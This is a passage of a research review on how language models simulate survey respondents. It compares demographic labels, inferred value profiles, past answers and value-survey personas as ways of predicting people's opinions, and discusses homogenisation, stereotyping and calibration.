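The last column of the table comes from a version in which the models were given a conversation instead of a profile. GPT-5 played each respondent asking a chatbot for career or investment advice and mentioned the demographic facts in the conversation. One user, for example, began by saying he was 57 and had a clerical job in Serbia. The homogenisation rate fell for every model, and the average fell from 66% to 44%.

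Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of labels triggers a stereotype, whereas a conversation presents the same facts alongside evidence about the individual. However, GPT-5 made up that evidence after being given the respondents' demographics but not their values, so the conversations contained no real information about what the respondents believed.

GPT-5.1's accuracy was 0.54 after career conversations and 0.57 after investment conversations, both lower than with no information about the person. Its answers had moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy stayed at about 0.60 after both kinds of conversation, but its answers remained homogenised.

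Eighty real conversations from the PRISM dataset are better evidence. In three of the four models tested, answers after a real conversation were clearly further from the group's centre than answers after a profile. But the researchers measured only this distance, so the answers may have been more varied without being more accurate.

### Flattened groups with wider gaps between them

Some researchers complain that models flatten groups, and others that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Both complaints can be true of the same model, because flattening usually means understating the variation within a group.

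Suppose Dolores's neighbours rate the hospital bus from 1 to 10, and two equally large age groups give average ratings of 5 and 6. The invented figures below show how the share of variance explained by age changes when a model reduces the spread within each group, and when it also widens the gap between the two averages.

| Source of ratings | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Variance explained by age |
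|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5 and 6 | 2 | 6% |
| Model that flattens | 5 and 6 | 1 | 20% |
| Model that flattens and exaggerates | 4.5 and 6.5 | 1 | 50% |

The second row has a positive stereotyping index even though the model got both averages right. So a positive index alone doesn't show that a model has exaggerated a difference between groups.

Zhong and colleagues measured the spread within groups and the distance between groups separately. With profiles, the spread within groups was 49% to 75% of the human spread in six of the seven models. In five models, the distance between groups was 3% to 77% larger than among people.

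GPT-5.1 resembles the second row, with 55% of the human spread and slightly smaller gaps between groups than in the real data. Qwen2.5-72B resembles the third row, with 57% of the spread and gaps 46% too large. QwQ-32B is an exception, with the most inflated gaps but a normal spread.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, found that Llama-3.1-8B made socioeconomic groups both more uniform and more distinct from one another than they are among real people. They gave the model detailed demographic profiles of 2,000 World Values Survey respondents, then divided the real and simulated answers into three groups by socioeconomic status. They scored how well the groups separated, with values near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, separate clusters. The score was −0.02 for the real respondents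 and 0.19 for the simulated ones.

### Is this just good guessing?

The best guess from a demographic label is the group's typical answer, so a model given only labels should give answers close to it. On this view, a high homogenisation rate is a sign of competence.

The permutation test doesn't answer this objection, because a competent guesser would pass it too. The objection explains the wider gaps between groups less well. A model that always gave each group's centre would reproduce the distances between the centres exactly, but five of Zhong and colleagues' seven models made them larger.

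A defender could reply that some kinds of good guessing widen gaps. In Dolores's town, guessing each age group's most common answer turned a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. This may well explain part of what Chen, Zhu and Zheng found when models had to give a single answer. But the gap shouldn't widen when a model gives a probability for each option, since the probabilities can reflect disagreement within a group.

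On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B's median index fell from 0.136 to 0.054 when it gave probabilities. Sonnet's hardly changed (0.107 and 0.103), and on the American questions it rose from 0.081 to 0.104. For Sonnet at least, the exaggeration comes from its estimates of what people think, not just from the format of its answers.

Good guesses should also be accurate. The lookup table does what the objection describes, giving everyone the most common answer among people like them, and the models at best tied with it. I think the objection explains most of the flattening but not the exaggerated gaps, and that users who accept less variety for the sake of accuracy don't get more accurate answers.

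### Getting the direction wrong

When simulating Koreans, models often got wrong which of two groups was more in favour, a more basic error than exaggerating the gap between them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared 640 invented Korean personas with national surveys on eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate. GPT-6-sol played each persona, using its sex, age, education and region as well as a written life story.

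The researchers made 110 comparisons between pairs of demographic groups. GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, and the other ten were ties. For example, 53% of real people aged 60 or over preferred stricter environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, compared with 49% of those under 30. Among the personas, 32% of the older group and 39% of the younger group preferred penalties. None of the five other models tested got the direction right in more than half of the comparisons.

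Many of these comparisons are not very informative, because most of the real differences were 5 points or less. On some questions nearly all the personas gave the same answer, so the direction was only the difference between 99% and 100%. But GPT-6-sol did no better on the 39 larger differences, where it matched the direction of 14 and reversed 19.

The models did better in a second test, based on a 2017 poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Here the profiles came from real respondents and included the party they supported. When two demographic or political groups differed by more than 5 points, the models usually identified which one was more in favour. Their estimates of each group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. Including party may explain the better result, which would fit the evidence from American votes, but the topic and the source of the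 profiles also changed.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models recovered the direction of group differences in American surveys 57 to 70% of the time. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95% of the time, so the models' errors were not due to noisy human data. Adjusting the models' confidence to fit human answers made their predictions more accurate overall but could not correct the order of the groups.

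### One label among many facts

Experiments that give a model a single label may overstate how much that label would matter in a fuller profile. Zhou and colleagues changed one fact about a person, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how far the odds of the model's two possible answers shifted. In base models, as opposed to chatbots, the same fact had only 2 to 10% as much effect inside a full profile as it had by itself. The results don't show whether the other facts changed the meaning of this one or the longer prompt simply diluted its effect.

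Adding a few facts to a profile is probably not enough. The American profiles in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study contained seven facts, and political views still dominated some of the answers.

### Instructions, value statements and life histories

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to stereotype. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 people from Understanding Society, a British survey that has interviewed the same households every year since 2009. Their instruction began "Do not assume that one demographic attribute determines another" and told the model to preserve uncertainty when information was missing.

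They compared this with adding facts about people's lives, taken from their earlier answers on topics such as work, health and money. In one version, the prompt included the five facts most relevant to the question. LifeMem, the researchers' own method, also trains a separate small add-on to the model on each person's history.

The table shows how far the variation within simulated groups was from the variation within real ones, so lower numbers are better.

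| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.384 | 0.362 | 0.346 |
| Profile and anti-stereotyping instruction | 0.407 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| Profile and five facts from other people's lives | 0.343 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| Profile and five relevant facts from the person's life | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.267 |
| LifeMem | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.252 |

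The instruction made the result worse for two models and barely changed it for the third. This may be partly because its wording covers inferring one demographic attribute from another but not inferring opinions from demographics. More fundamentally, an instruction gives the model no new information about how members of a group differ.

Value statements give the model new information, but they increased homogenisation in the one test that Zhong and colleagues ran. The researchers took statements such as "this user strongly values family" from people's own survey answers and added them to the demographic profiles. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements reinforced the stereotype because values are correlated with demographics. They did not report whether accuracy changed. A model with better information about a person could still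 have a high rate, because a cautious guess usually falls between the group's centre and the person's real answer.

Life histories improved the results of all three models in Wang and colleagues' study, but more than half of the improvement from five relevant facts also appeared when the facts came from other people's lives. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving each simulated person a different prompt. Relevant facts from the person's own life added a smaller improvement. The study scored only groups, so it doesn't show whether those facts brought the simulated answers closer to that person's real answers.

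## Value profiles inferred from a person's ratings

Few experiments so far have compared demographic labels, values and past answers under equal conditions. Hwang and colleagues compared labels with past answers without training the model on either, and Orlikowski and colleagues trained models on labels but had no information about what the raters valued. Sorensen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a separate copy of the same model for each kind of description, using the same people's ratings, and then testing how well each copy predicted new people's ratings.

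### The encoder and the decoder

The encoder model writes a value profile from a person's past ratings. It is prompted to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the person may have, general enough to apply to other situations. It may speculate as long as the list is exhaustive. One profile of a person who had rated chatbot conversations for toxicity listed a high tolerance for strong language and insults first, then a focus on intent over impact.

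The decoder takes the profile and a new item, and gives a probability for each possible rating. Suppose Dolores has rated 20 online comments. The encoder might read 12 of those ratings and write that she dislikes personal insults but doesn't mind swearing. The decoder would then use that profile to predict how she rated the other eight comments.

Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's small open model Gemma 2. They used Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Gemma 2 as encoders. They did not train the encoders further, partly to keep the profiles readable. An encoder trained together with the decoder might have learned to write text that helped the decoder but made no sense to people.

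### Usable information

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top choice was right, so it doesn't change when a description raises the probability of the right answer from 55% to 90%. Sorensen and colleagues therefore also measured loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Loss is 0 when p is 1 and rises steeply as p approaches 0.

They define the usable information in a description as the amount by which it reduces the average loss on held-out ratings:

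usable information = H(rating | item) − H(rating | item, description)

The first H is the average loss of a decoder trained without a description of the rater, and the second is the average loss of a decoder trained with one. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat.

The idea of usable information comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which measures information by what a given class of models can do with it. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the original is far more useful to any real reader. Under the paper's measure, processing can create usable information, so a value profile could in principle be more useful to a decoder than the ratings it was inferred from.

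In Dolores's town, for example, half of the 600 residents support the hospital bus, so a model with no information about a resident does best by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. Its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, for every resident. If the model receives a resident's age group, it can give 0.6 to that group's more common answer. If it instead receives the resident's value, in this case whether they believe that looking after neighbours is a duty, it can give 0.8 to the likelier answer. That answer is correct for 80% of residents, with a loss of 0.223 each, and wrong for the other 20%, with a loss of 1.609 each, so the average loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500.

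| What the model receives | Correct guesses | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| Age group | 60% | 0.673 | 0.020 nats |
| Value | 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 nats |
| Age group and value | 80% | 0.500 | 0.193 nats |

The value's advantage over age looks larger when measured by usable information or variance explained than when measured by correct guesses. A description that keeps 70% of the usable information may therefore keep more than 70% of the gain in accuracy.

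An estimate of usable information can be negative, although the true value can't be, because a model can always ignore a description that doesn't help. Negative estimates occur because a model may learn accidental patterns in its training data that don't hold for new people. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) warns that the estimate may be far from the true value when the dataset is small.

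### Six datasets, tested on new raters

| Dataset | What people judged | Options | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one poll) | US opinion questions | 2–6 | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 3 | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 3 | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hate speech | Toxicity of online comments | 2 | 864 | 37,000 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply is better | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 |
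| Habermas | UK opinion statements | 7 | 259 | 3,100 |

Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in ValuePrism as a separate rater, in place of a person. ValuePrism is therefore a good test of whether an encoder can recover a value from judgements that express it, but only the other three large datasets show how well this works for people, who hold many values at once.

The researchers trained the decoders on half of the raters and tested them on the other half, using five random splits. They also divided each person's ratings at random, using at least two to write the profile and at least two to test the decoder's predictions. Because the test raters were new, a decoder could not succeed by recognizing individuals from unusual combinations of labels, as Orlikowski's models had done.

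In the four main conditions, the decoder received the item alone, the item with all of the rater's demographic labels, the item with a value profile, or the item with some of the rater's past answers. The maximum number of past answers was 32 for most of the large datasets, 16 for DICES and 8 for the two small ones.

### Past answers first, then profiles, then labels

The table gives accuracy on new raters, with usable information in nats in brackets. The profiles are those written by Gemini.

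| Dataset | Nothing | Demographics | Value profile | Past answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% | none recorded | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |
| DICES | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| PRISM | 56.6% | 58.6% (0.005) | 60.4% (0.020) | 58.0% (0.009) |
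| Habermas | 24.8% | 25.3% (0.016) | 25.8% (0.022) | 27.9% (0.042) |

Past answers were the most useful description of a rater on all four large datasets. Value profiles came next except on OpinionQA, and demographics added almost nothing to predictions about toxicity and hate speech. The demographic labels for hate speech included whether the rater had been a target of toxic comments, but this gave no usable information by itself. The weak results for demographics agree with what Orlikowski and colleagues found for new raters, though here the same training made value profiles useful.

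Profiles improve accuracy modestly, by about four percentage points on the two toxicity tasks. Ratings still depend mostly on the text itself, as Hu and Collier found, or on something about the rater that neither a profile nor a few past answers reveal.

On the four large datasets, the profiles kept 71% to 94% of the usable information in past answers. The 94% figure is for ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a single value. For human raters, the range was 71% to 76%.

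Those percentages probably make the profiles look somewhat better than they are, because the encoder could use all the ratings set aside for it, while the decoder received a limited number of past answers. DICES raters gave about 400 ratings each on average, so the encoder often received about 200, while the decoder received at most 16. Adding past answers was still improving the predictions at that limit.

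On OpinionQA, a value profile gave the same amount of usable information as eight past answers (0.117 nats). On DICES and hate speech, it was equivalent to between four and eight. If a prompt has room for a dozen or more of a person's own ratings on the same task, those ratings will probably predict their next one better than a summary of everything they have rated.

The quality of a profile also depends heavily on the encoder. On hate speech, Gemini's profiles gave 0.060 nats, compared with 0.026 for the larger Gemma model's and 0.014 for the smaller one's. On DICES, predictions were worse with either Gemma model's profiles than with no description. Many of the smaller model's profiles of DICES raters listed items such as honesty, respect and open-mindedness, which could describe almost anyone. Gemini's profiles more often recorded how strict or lenient a rater was, which the decoder needed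 for its predictions.

### Why demographics won on political opinions

The results that Sorensen and colleagues report for single labels support their view that demographics beat value profiles on OpinionQA because of political affiliation.

| Label given alone (OpinionQA) | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.091 |
| Party | 0.069 |
| Religion | 0.022 |
| Religious attendance | 0.016 |
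| Race | 0.004 |
| Marital status | 0.004 |
| Sex, education or income | 0.002 each |
| Region or citizenship | 0.000 each |
| *All 11 labels* | *0.128* |

Ideology alone gave 71% as much usable information as all 11 labels together. The researchers also grouped the labels into "value columns", which gave 0.106 nats, and "identity columns", which gave 0.015. The value columns presumably include politics and religion, and the identity columns facts such as race and sex. A value profile gave 0.117 nats, nearly eight times as much as the identity columns. Age was not among the 11 labels, so the result doesn't show how much it would have helped.

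On OpinionQA, a person's own summary of their politics predicted their answers slightly better than the beliefs a model inferred from some of those answers.

Some of these profiles describe values only loosely. Gemini's OpinionQA profiles include entries such as "Gun control advocate" and "Leans Democrat, but not strongly partisan". One profile follows the survey almost item by item, listing the person's views on free college tuition and a preference for larger homes over walkable neighbourhoods. Despite the instruction to write general beliefs, such a profile is partly a paraphrase of past answers.

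### Adding labels to a profile

Combining demographics with value profiles clearly improved results on the two opinion surveys. On OpinionQA, the combination gave 0.158 nats, as much as 32 past answers did. On Habermas, it gave 0.053 nats, more than any other description, though that dataset is small.

On OpinionQA, the demographic labels evidently contained information that the value profile had missed, most likely the person's exact political affiliation. On DICES, hate speech and PRISM, combining the labels with the profile gave slightly less usable information than the profile alone, though the differences are small enough to be noise. On DICES and hate speech, the combination also gave less than the person's past answers. Sorensen and colleagues' conclusion that the combination generally performs best is too strong for these three datasets.

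*ExpertIVS* (2026) found a similar redundancy using written descriptions of people's values based on the World Values Survey. Removing demographics from the descriptions lowered the accuracy of simulated answers only from 90.78% to 90.54%, because the descriptions already contained direct evidence about the answers.

### Grouping people by profile

A group doesn't have to share an age or a country. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters by which value profile best predicted their ratings, in four steps:

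1. They picked 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. The decoder predicted the rating of every item under every candidate profile.
3. For each rater, they added up the loss that each candidate would give on the ratings set aside for fitting.
4. They searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles with the lowest total loss when each rater got the best-fitting profile in the set.

A new rater joins the cluster whose profile best fits some of their ratings. Unlike most earlier clustering methods, this one works even when raters haven't judged any of the same items.

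| Usable information | OpinionQA | DICES | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single label | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.002 (country) | 0.010 (importance of religion) |
| 2 clusters | 0.088 | 0.064 | −0.004 |
| 4 clusters | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| 8 clusters | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.036 |
| A profile for each person | 0.117 | 0.074 | 0.060 |

With four clusters, the profiles beat the best single demographic label on all three datasets, though two clusters were enough on DICES. One of those two profiles describes a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other describes a strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech. With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of ages, sexes, races, education levels and countries. People evidently differ in how strict they are about toxicity, but you can't tell who is strict from these demographic labels.

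In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the encoder had not received anyone's political label. So when a demographic or political division matters, clustering can find it without anyone specifying it in advance.

The comparison with labels is not quite even, because assigning someone to a cluster requires some of their past ratings, while assigning a country label requires asking only one question. A developer can't use the clusters for a new user without first asking them to rate something.

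Eight shared profiles also predicted ratings better than individually written ones on DICES, even though a profile written for one person should fit that person more closely. This is probably because the clustering procedure tests candidate profiles against the person's known ratings and keeps the best, while the encoder writes a single profile without testing it. The encoder's profiles were therefore not the best available. Writing several profiles for each person and keeping the one that best predicts their known ratings might be an easy improvement.

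Eight clusters were a poor substitute for individual profiles on the other two large datasets. They kept 46% of the information in past answers on hate speech and 23% on ValuePrism, compared with 77% on OpinionQA and 93% on DICES. A few shared profiles might therefore be enough for some tasks, while others might require a separate profile for each person.

### Testing whether meaning and confidence can be trusted

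A decoder could make good predictions from irrelevant features of a profile, such as its length or an accidental phrase. To test for this, Sorensen and colleagues found, for each item, the two profiles out of 100 that led to the most different predictions. They showed Gemini both profiles and both sets of probabilities, and asked it to match each profile to its probabilities.

On one item, whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, Gemini had to match two value profiles with two sets of decoder probabilities. One profile put the collective good over individual needs, and the other strongly favoured individual liberty. The decoder gave 92% to "moral" in one set and 94% to "immoral" in the other. The correct answer paired the liberty profile with the set that favoured "moral".

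Gemini was right 92% to 96% of the time on the four large datasets, 90% on Habermas and 80% on PRISM, compared with 50% for guessing on each. The decoder's largest changes therefore follow the ordinary meaning of the text. But the test used the most extreme pairs, so it shows less about small differences between profiles, and it had no human judges. It also doesn't show that a profile is true of the person, because a decoder could make predictions that fit a description the person would reject.

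The decoders were also well calibrated, meaning that when they gave an answer a probability of 70%, people chose it about 70% of the time. Two people with the same values can still disagree, and a well-calibrated decoder reflects this in its probabilities, which avoids the over-determination that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found in untrained models. The calibration came mostly from training, since decoders that received labels or past answers were similarly calibrated, while untrained models did worse.

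In a harder test, the researchers used 100 profiles as a simulated jury to predict how often real raters would agree about each item. The predictions correlated with actual agreement on all three datasets, with statistical significance on two, but explained less than 20% of the variance. Many items had only about five ratings, so the measure of actual agreement was noisy. Even so, the simulated jury is not yet precise enough for a developer to identify which particular items people will dispute.

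### Inferred values and stated values

These profiles predict a person's ratings from other ratings on the same task. "High tolerance for offensive language" is almost a description of how someone rates toxicity, so it would be surprising if it didn't help predict more of their toxicity ratings. Sorensen and colleagues found that a decoder made by averaging those trained on the other datasets did at least as well as an untrained one, so the ability to use profiles transfers to some extent. They did not test whether the profiles themselves transfer, for example whether a profile written from someone's ratings of comments would predict their views on taxes or a hospital bus service.

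The encoder's profiles are also partly guesses, because many different values can explain the same few ratings. One ValuePrism profile, apparently based on two judgements about helping homeless people, listed human rights, utilitarianism, collective responsibility, a positive view of government and possibly a religious belief in charity. All of these fit the two judgements, but a person who made them might hold only one.

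Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that people may not want a model to infer their values. They suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own. They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by characteristics they never chose. But the people in the study never saw their profiles, so the study doesn't show whether they would recognize themselves or whether their corrections would improve predictions.

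PRISM comes closest to a test of stated values. The researchers counted participants' descriptions of their values and their wishes about AI behaviour among 20 demographic facts. Alone, the descriptions of values gave 0.006 nats and the wishes about AI gave 0.011, compared with 0.020 for an inferred profile. These figures are too noisy to rank. A column that apparently records only the order in which the survey listed some options gave 0.013, more than either text, which must be an accident. Because of this noise, the calculation that PRISM profiles "preserved" 220% of the information in past answers also means very little.

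Information about people's values doesn't always predict their judgements better than demographics do. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used Reddit users' statements about themselves to predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Statements about demographics worked better than every other type of self-disclosure. However, five of a user's past comments, chosen for their similarity to the case, worked better than either demographic statements or many or all of the user's posts. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that a few relevant past answers can be better than the full set.

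Profiles may also lose much of their advantage without a trained decoder. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate how individual annotators judge and explain the relation between two sentences. Prompting two small models with profiles, 50 past examples or both gave limited and unstable results. Fine-tuning on each annotator's work did better. The profiles summarized labelling habits and writing style, so the study tests the profile format more than it tests values.

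Writing style may also explain why profiles did not help Sorensen and colleagues predict free text. They trained decoders on the Habermas dataset to predict the written reasons people gave for their opinions. Past examples helped, but neither profiles nor demographics did. Examples show that someone writes briefly or always opens with the same phrase, which a list of values leaves out. The dataset was also the smallest of the six, so the decoder may not have had enough training data.

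All the models in the main study are Google models from 2024. Gemini wrote much more useful profiles of toxicity raters than the Gemma models did, so a current model might write even better ones. On OpinionQA, however, the larger Gemma model matched Gemini (0.120 nats against 0.117), so a stronger encoder may not help much on every task.

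## Personas built from answers to values surveys

Sorensen and colleagues inferred value profiles from ratings on a task, and the model then had to predict ratings on that same task. Values surveys cover more general questions, such as how important tradition, religion or success is to a person, and researchers can turn the answers into sentences for a prompt. If those sentences predict opinions on other subjects better than demographic labels do, the case for describing people by their values is much stronger.

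### Training a model on a group's values

In *From Values to Opinions*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) trained values into a model instead of only describing them in the prompt. They grouped 54,763 European Social Survey respondents into 100 clusters with similar scores on Schwartz's ten values, each scored from 1 to 6. They then averaged the scores within each cluster, and within each of 28 countries, to get 128 value profiles. For each profile, they fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta.

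The model was trained on short arguments, each labelled with the values it expresses. If the group scored at least 3 on every value in an argument, the model learned to write "I would say" and then the argument. Otherwise it learned to write "I would not say". In another exercise, it learned to give the group's score for a value on the questionnaire's scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

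The researchers then asked each model 123 other questions from the survey, about trust, well-being, politics and democracy. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, their average squared error was 0.099. Ordinary LLaMA-7B, prompted with the group's scores and definitions of the values, had an error of 0.137. ChatGPT with the same prompt had an error of 0.169, partly because it often refused to answer.

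Training therefore helped overall, but on questions about democracy the prompted LLaMA had about half the error of the trained one. An average squared error of 0.099 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.31, nearly a third of the scale. The study made predictions only for groups and did not try demographic labels, so it can't show which kind of description works better.

### Value statements about individuals

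Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, compared demographic statements with value statements for individuals. They turned every possible answer to 253 World Values Survey questions into a sentence, such as "I feel very secure these days." This gave them an average of 242 value statements for each of about 93,000 people. They also wrote up to 31 demographic statements per person, covering facts such as country, age, religion, income and parents' education, but not political identity.

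For each of 800 people, the models had to predict 39 answers, three from each of 13 topics. The researchers repeated this with three sets of questions. In the broad version of the test, a model only had to choose between options such as "agree" and "disagree", while in the fine version it also had to predict the strength of the answer.

| What GPT-4o received | Broad options | Fine options |
|---|---|---|
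| Nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| Demographic statements | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| 50 value statements | 60.6% | not reported |
| 200 value statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| *Most common answer worldwide, no model* | *65.0%* | *48.7%* |

With broad options, matching the demographics took 50 value statements, and beating them by three points took 200. Adding demographics to the value statements brought no significant gain. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics can't replace a precise description of someone's values.

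The rest of the table makes that conclusion look less certain. With fine options, demographics beat 200 value statements by five points. GPT-4o always scored below a rule that predicts the world's most common answer for everyone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models tested, scored 64.7% with 200 statements and broad options, slightly below that rule. If a model uses both kinds of description poorly, comparing its scores on them reveals little about which is more useful.

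### What training on the statements added

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on other respondents' answers. With 200 value statements per person, its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 74.7% on broad options and from 38.0% to 60.6% on fine-grained ones. The statements therefore contained useful information that the models had mostly failed to use without fine-tuning.

A method without a language model came close to the language model's accuracy. It found the respondents whose answers were most similar to the person's and predicted their most common answer, which was right 73.7% of the time on broad options. It needed about 92,000 respondents, while the language model trained on 1,600 per question. With only 1,600 respondents to search, the method was right 70.4% of the time.

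The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on demographic statements, on value statements, and on an equal mix of the two. This is the study's fairest comparison of the two kinds of description. The scores are for broad options.

| Training examples | Tested with demographics | Tested with value statements |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 67.4% | 63.8% |
| Value statements | 62.8% | 73.5% |
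| Half of each | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Always predicting the most common answer worldwide gave 65.0% accuracy. Demographics added two to three percentage points to this, and value statements added eight or nine. So a model trained to use value statements predicts individuals clearly better than one trained to use demographics, even when the demographics include country and religion. But 200 statements make up most of a long questionnaire, and few people would answer that many questions for a chatbot profile.

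### Simulating whole populations with ten answers

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used each person's answers to only ten World Values Survey questions, the ones behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) uses the same ten questions and Jiang and colleagues' sentence templates to make profiles for testing reward models.

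A language model wrote a one-sentence descriptor, beginning with "You", for every possible answer. It was instructed to word the descriptors so that they blocked broader inferences. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality should not come across as conservative about everything. The simulated answers were less accurate without this precaution, so even a sentence about a value can trigger a stereotype.

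To simulate Moldova, the researchers sampled real Moldovan respondents and gave a model the ten descriptors for each. The model then answered a new question as each person. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option, averaged the results, and compared the average answer with that of real Moldovans.

They did this for 35 questions and 12 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families. Nine of the ten countries lie at the edges of the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. The tenth is the United Kingdom, chosen as an example of a rich Western country.

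For most combinations of model and country, value personas had a lower error than prompts asking the model to answer as a typical human or a typical person from the country. They helped most in countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly, which narrowed the gap between countries. They also had a lower error than sociodemographic personas, which described respondents by facts such as age, gender and education.

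The descriptors also worked better than showing the model the ten original answers. Sorensen and colleagues found instead that past answers beat written profiles, but they trained their models and scored individuals. A model without that training may interpret "You…" sentences more easily than numbers on a scale.

The method needs values data from every country it simulates, whereas a prompt that only names the country needs none. The usefulness of the ten answers also varied by country. Including the answer to a question about national priorities improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

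All of these results concern populations. Abels and colleagues warn that they don't imply accurate predictions for individuals, because errors in individual predictions can cancel out in a national average.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, obtained a similar result for 22 groups of Americans in OpinionQA. They used 5% of the data to estimate how strongly each group's answers supported or opposed various values, duties and rights. They then put this profile in a prompt and had three models predict the group's most common answer to other questions. Accuracy was higher with the profile than with the group's name, rising from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4-32B.

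The profiles improved predictions on average, but not for every group. For Phi-4, they raised accuracy from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups and from 42.8% to 52.5% for racial groups, but lowered it from 60.3% to 57.2% for regions. For GLM-4-32B, they made predictions slightly worse for groups defined by party or ideology, whose names already describe a set of beliefs. Profiles seem to help most where the model makes poor use of the group's name.

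### Restoring the spread without moving the average

Value personas made the simulated answers more varied than country names did, but the answers still varied much less than real people's. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities. On an ordered scale, this also tends to pull the average towards the middle, so the answers become more varied but less accurate.

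Abels and colleagues' calibration corrects for this pull. If the model gives option *k*, with scale value *r*, a probability of *p*, the new probability is proportional to

p^(1/T) × exp(β × r).

The temperature T controls how spread out the answers are. The second factor shifts probability towards one end of the scale, and the researchers choose β to keep the average unchanged.

Suppose a model predicts how Dolores's neighbours will rate the hospital bus from 1 to 5, and assigns a 90% probability to a rating of 4. The invented example below uses a temperature of 2.

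| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 | 0.46 |
| Temperature only | 6% | 6% | 13% | 61% | 13% | 3.68 | 1.00 |
| Temperature and tilt | 2% | 3% | 10% | 65% | 19% | 3.95 | 0.81 |

Raising the temperature alone lowers the average rating by more than a quarter of a point. The tilt moves some probability back toward higher ratings, which restores the average and keeps most of the extra spread.

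The researchers chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions, so the choice did not depend on the spread they were trying to match. The calibrated answers were about as varied as real ones. However, calibration does not correct a wrong average, and it adds no information about who disagrees.

### When demographics still help

Abels and colleagues tested whether naming the person's country improved each kind of persona. Adding the country made a large difference to sociodemographic personas but only a modest one to value personas, apparently because the sentences in value personas already contained much of the information that the country's name would have added.

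*ExpertIVS* shows that this depends on whether the profile covers the subject of the question. The study used 480 World Values Survey respondents, 40 from each of 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a series of specialists, wrote 14 short narratives about each person, 13 summarizing their answers on different topics and one summarizing their demographics. A model then filled in the questionnaire as that person.

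When the profile summarized the same answers the model had to give, removing the demographics made almost no difference. The researchers then hid one topic at a time and had the model infer the answers on that topic from the rest of the profile. Accuracy was 57.4% with demographics and 54.8% without them. So knowing someone's age, country and education may help a model guess their views on migration if the profile doesn't mention it.

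Part of that gain may come from facts that are closely related to values. The demographic section included the person's religion, so the model still had a strong clue when the researchers hid the section on religious values.

When the model inferred people's demographics from the value narratives alone, its accuracy ranged from 39.5% for Kenyans to 59.2% for Britons, and it usually got age and education wrong. The narratives therefore did not make demographics redundant by revealing them.

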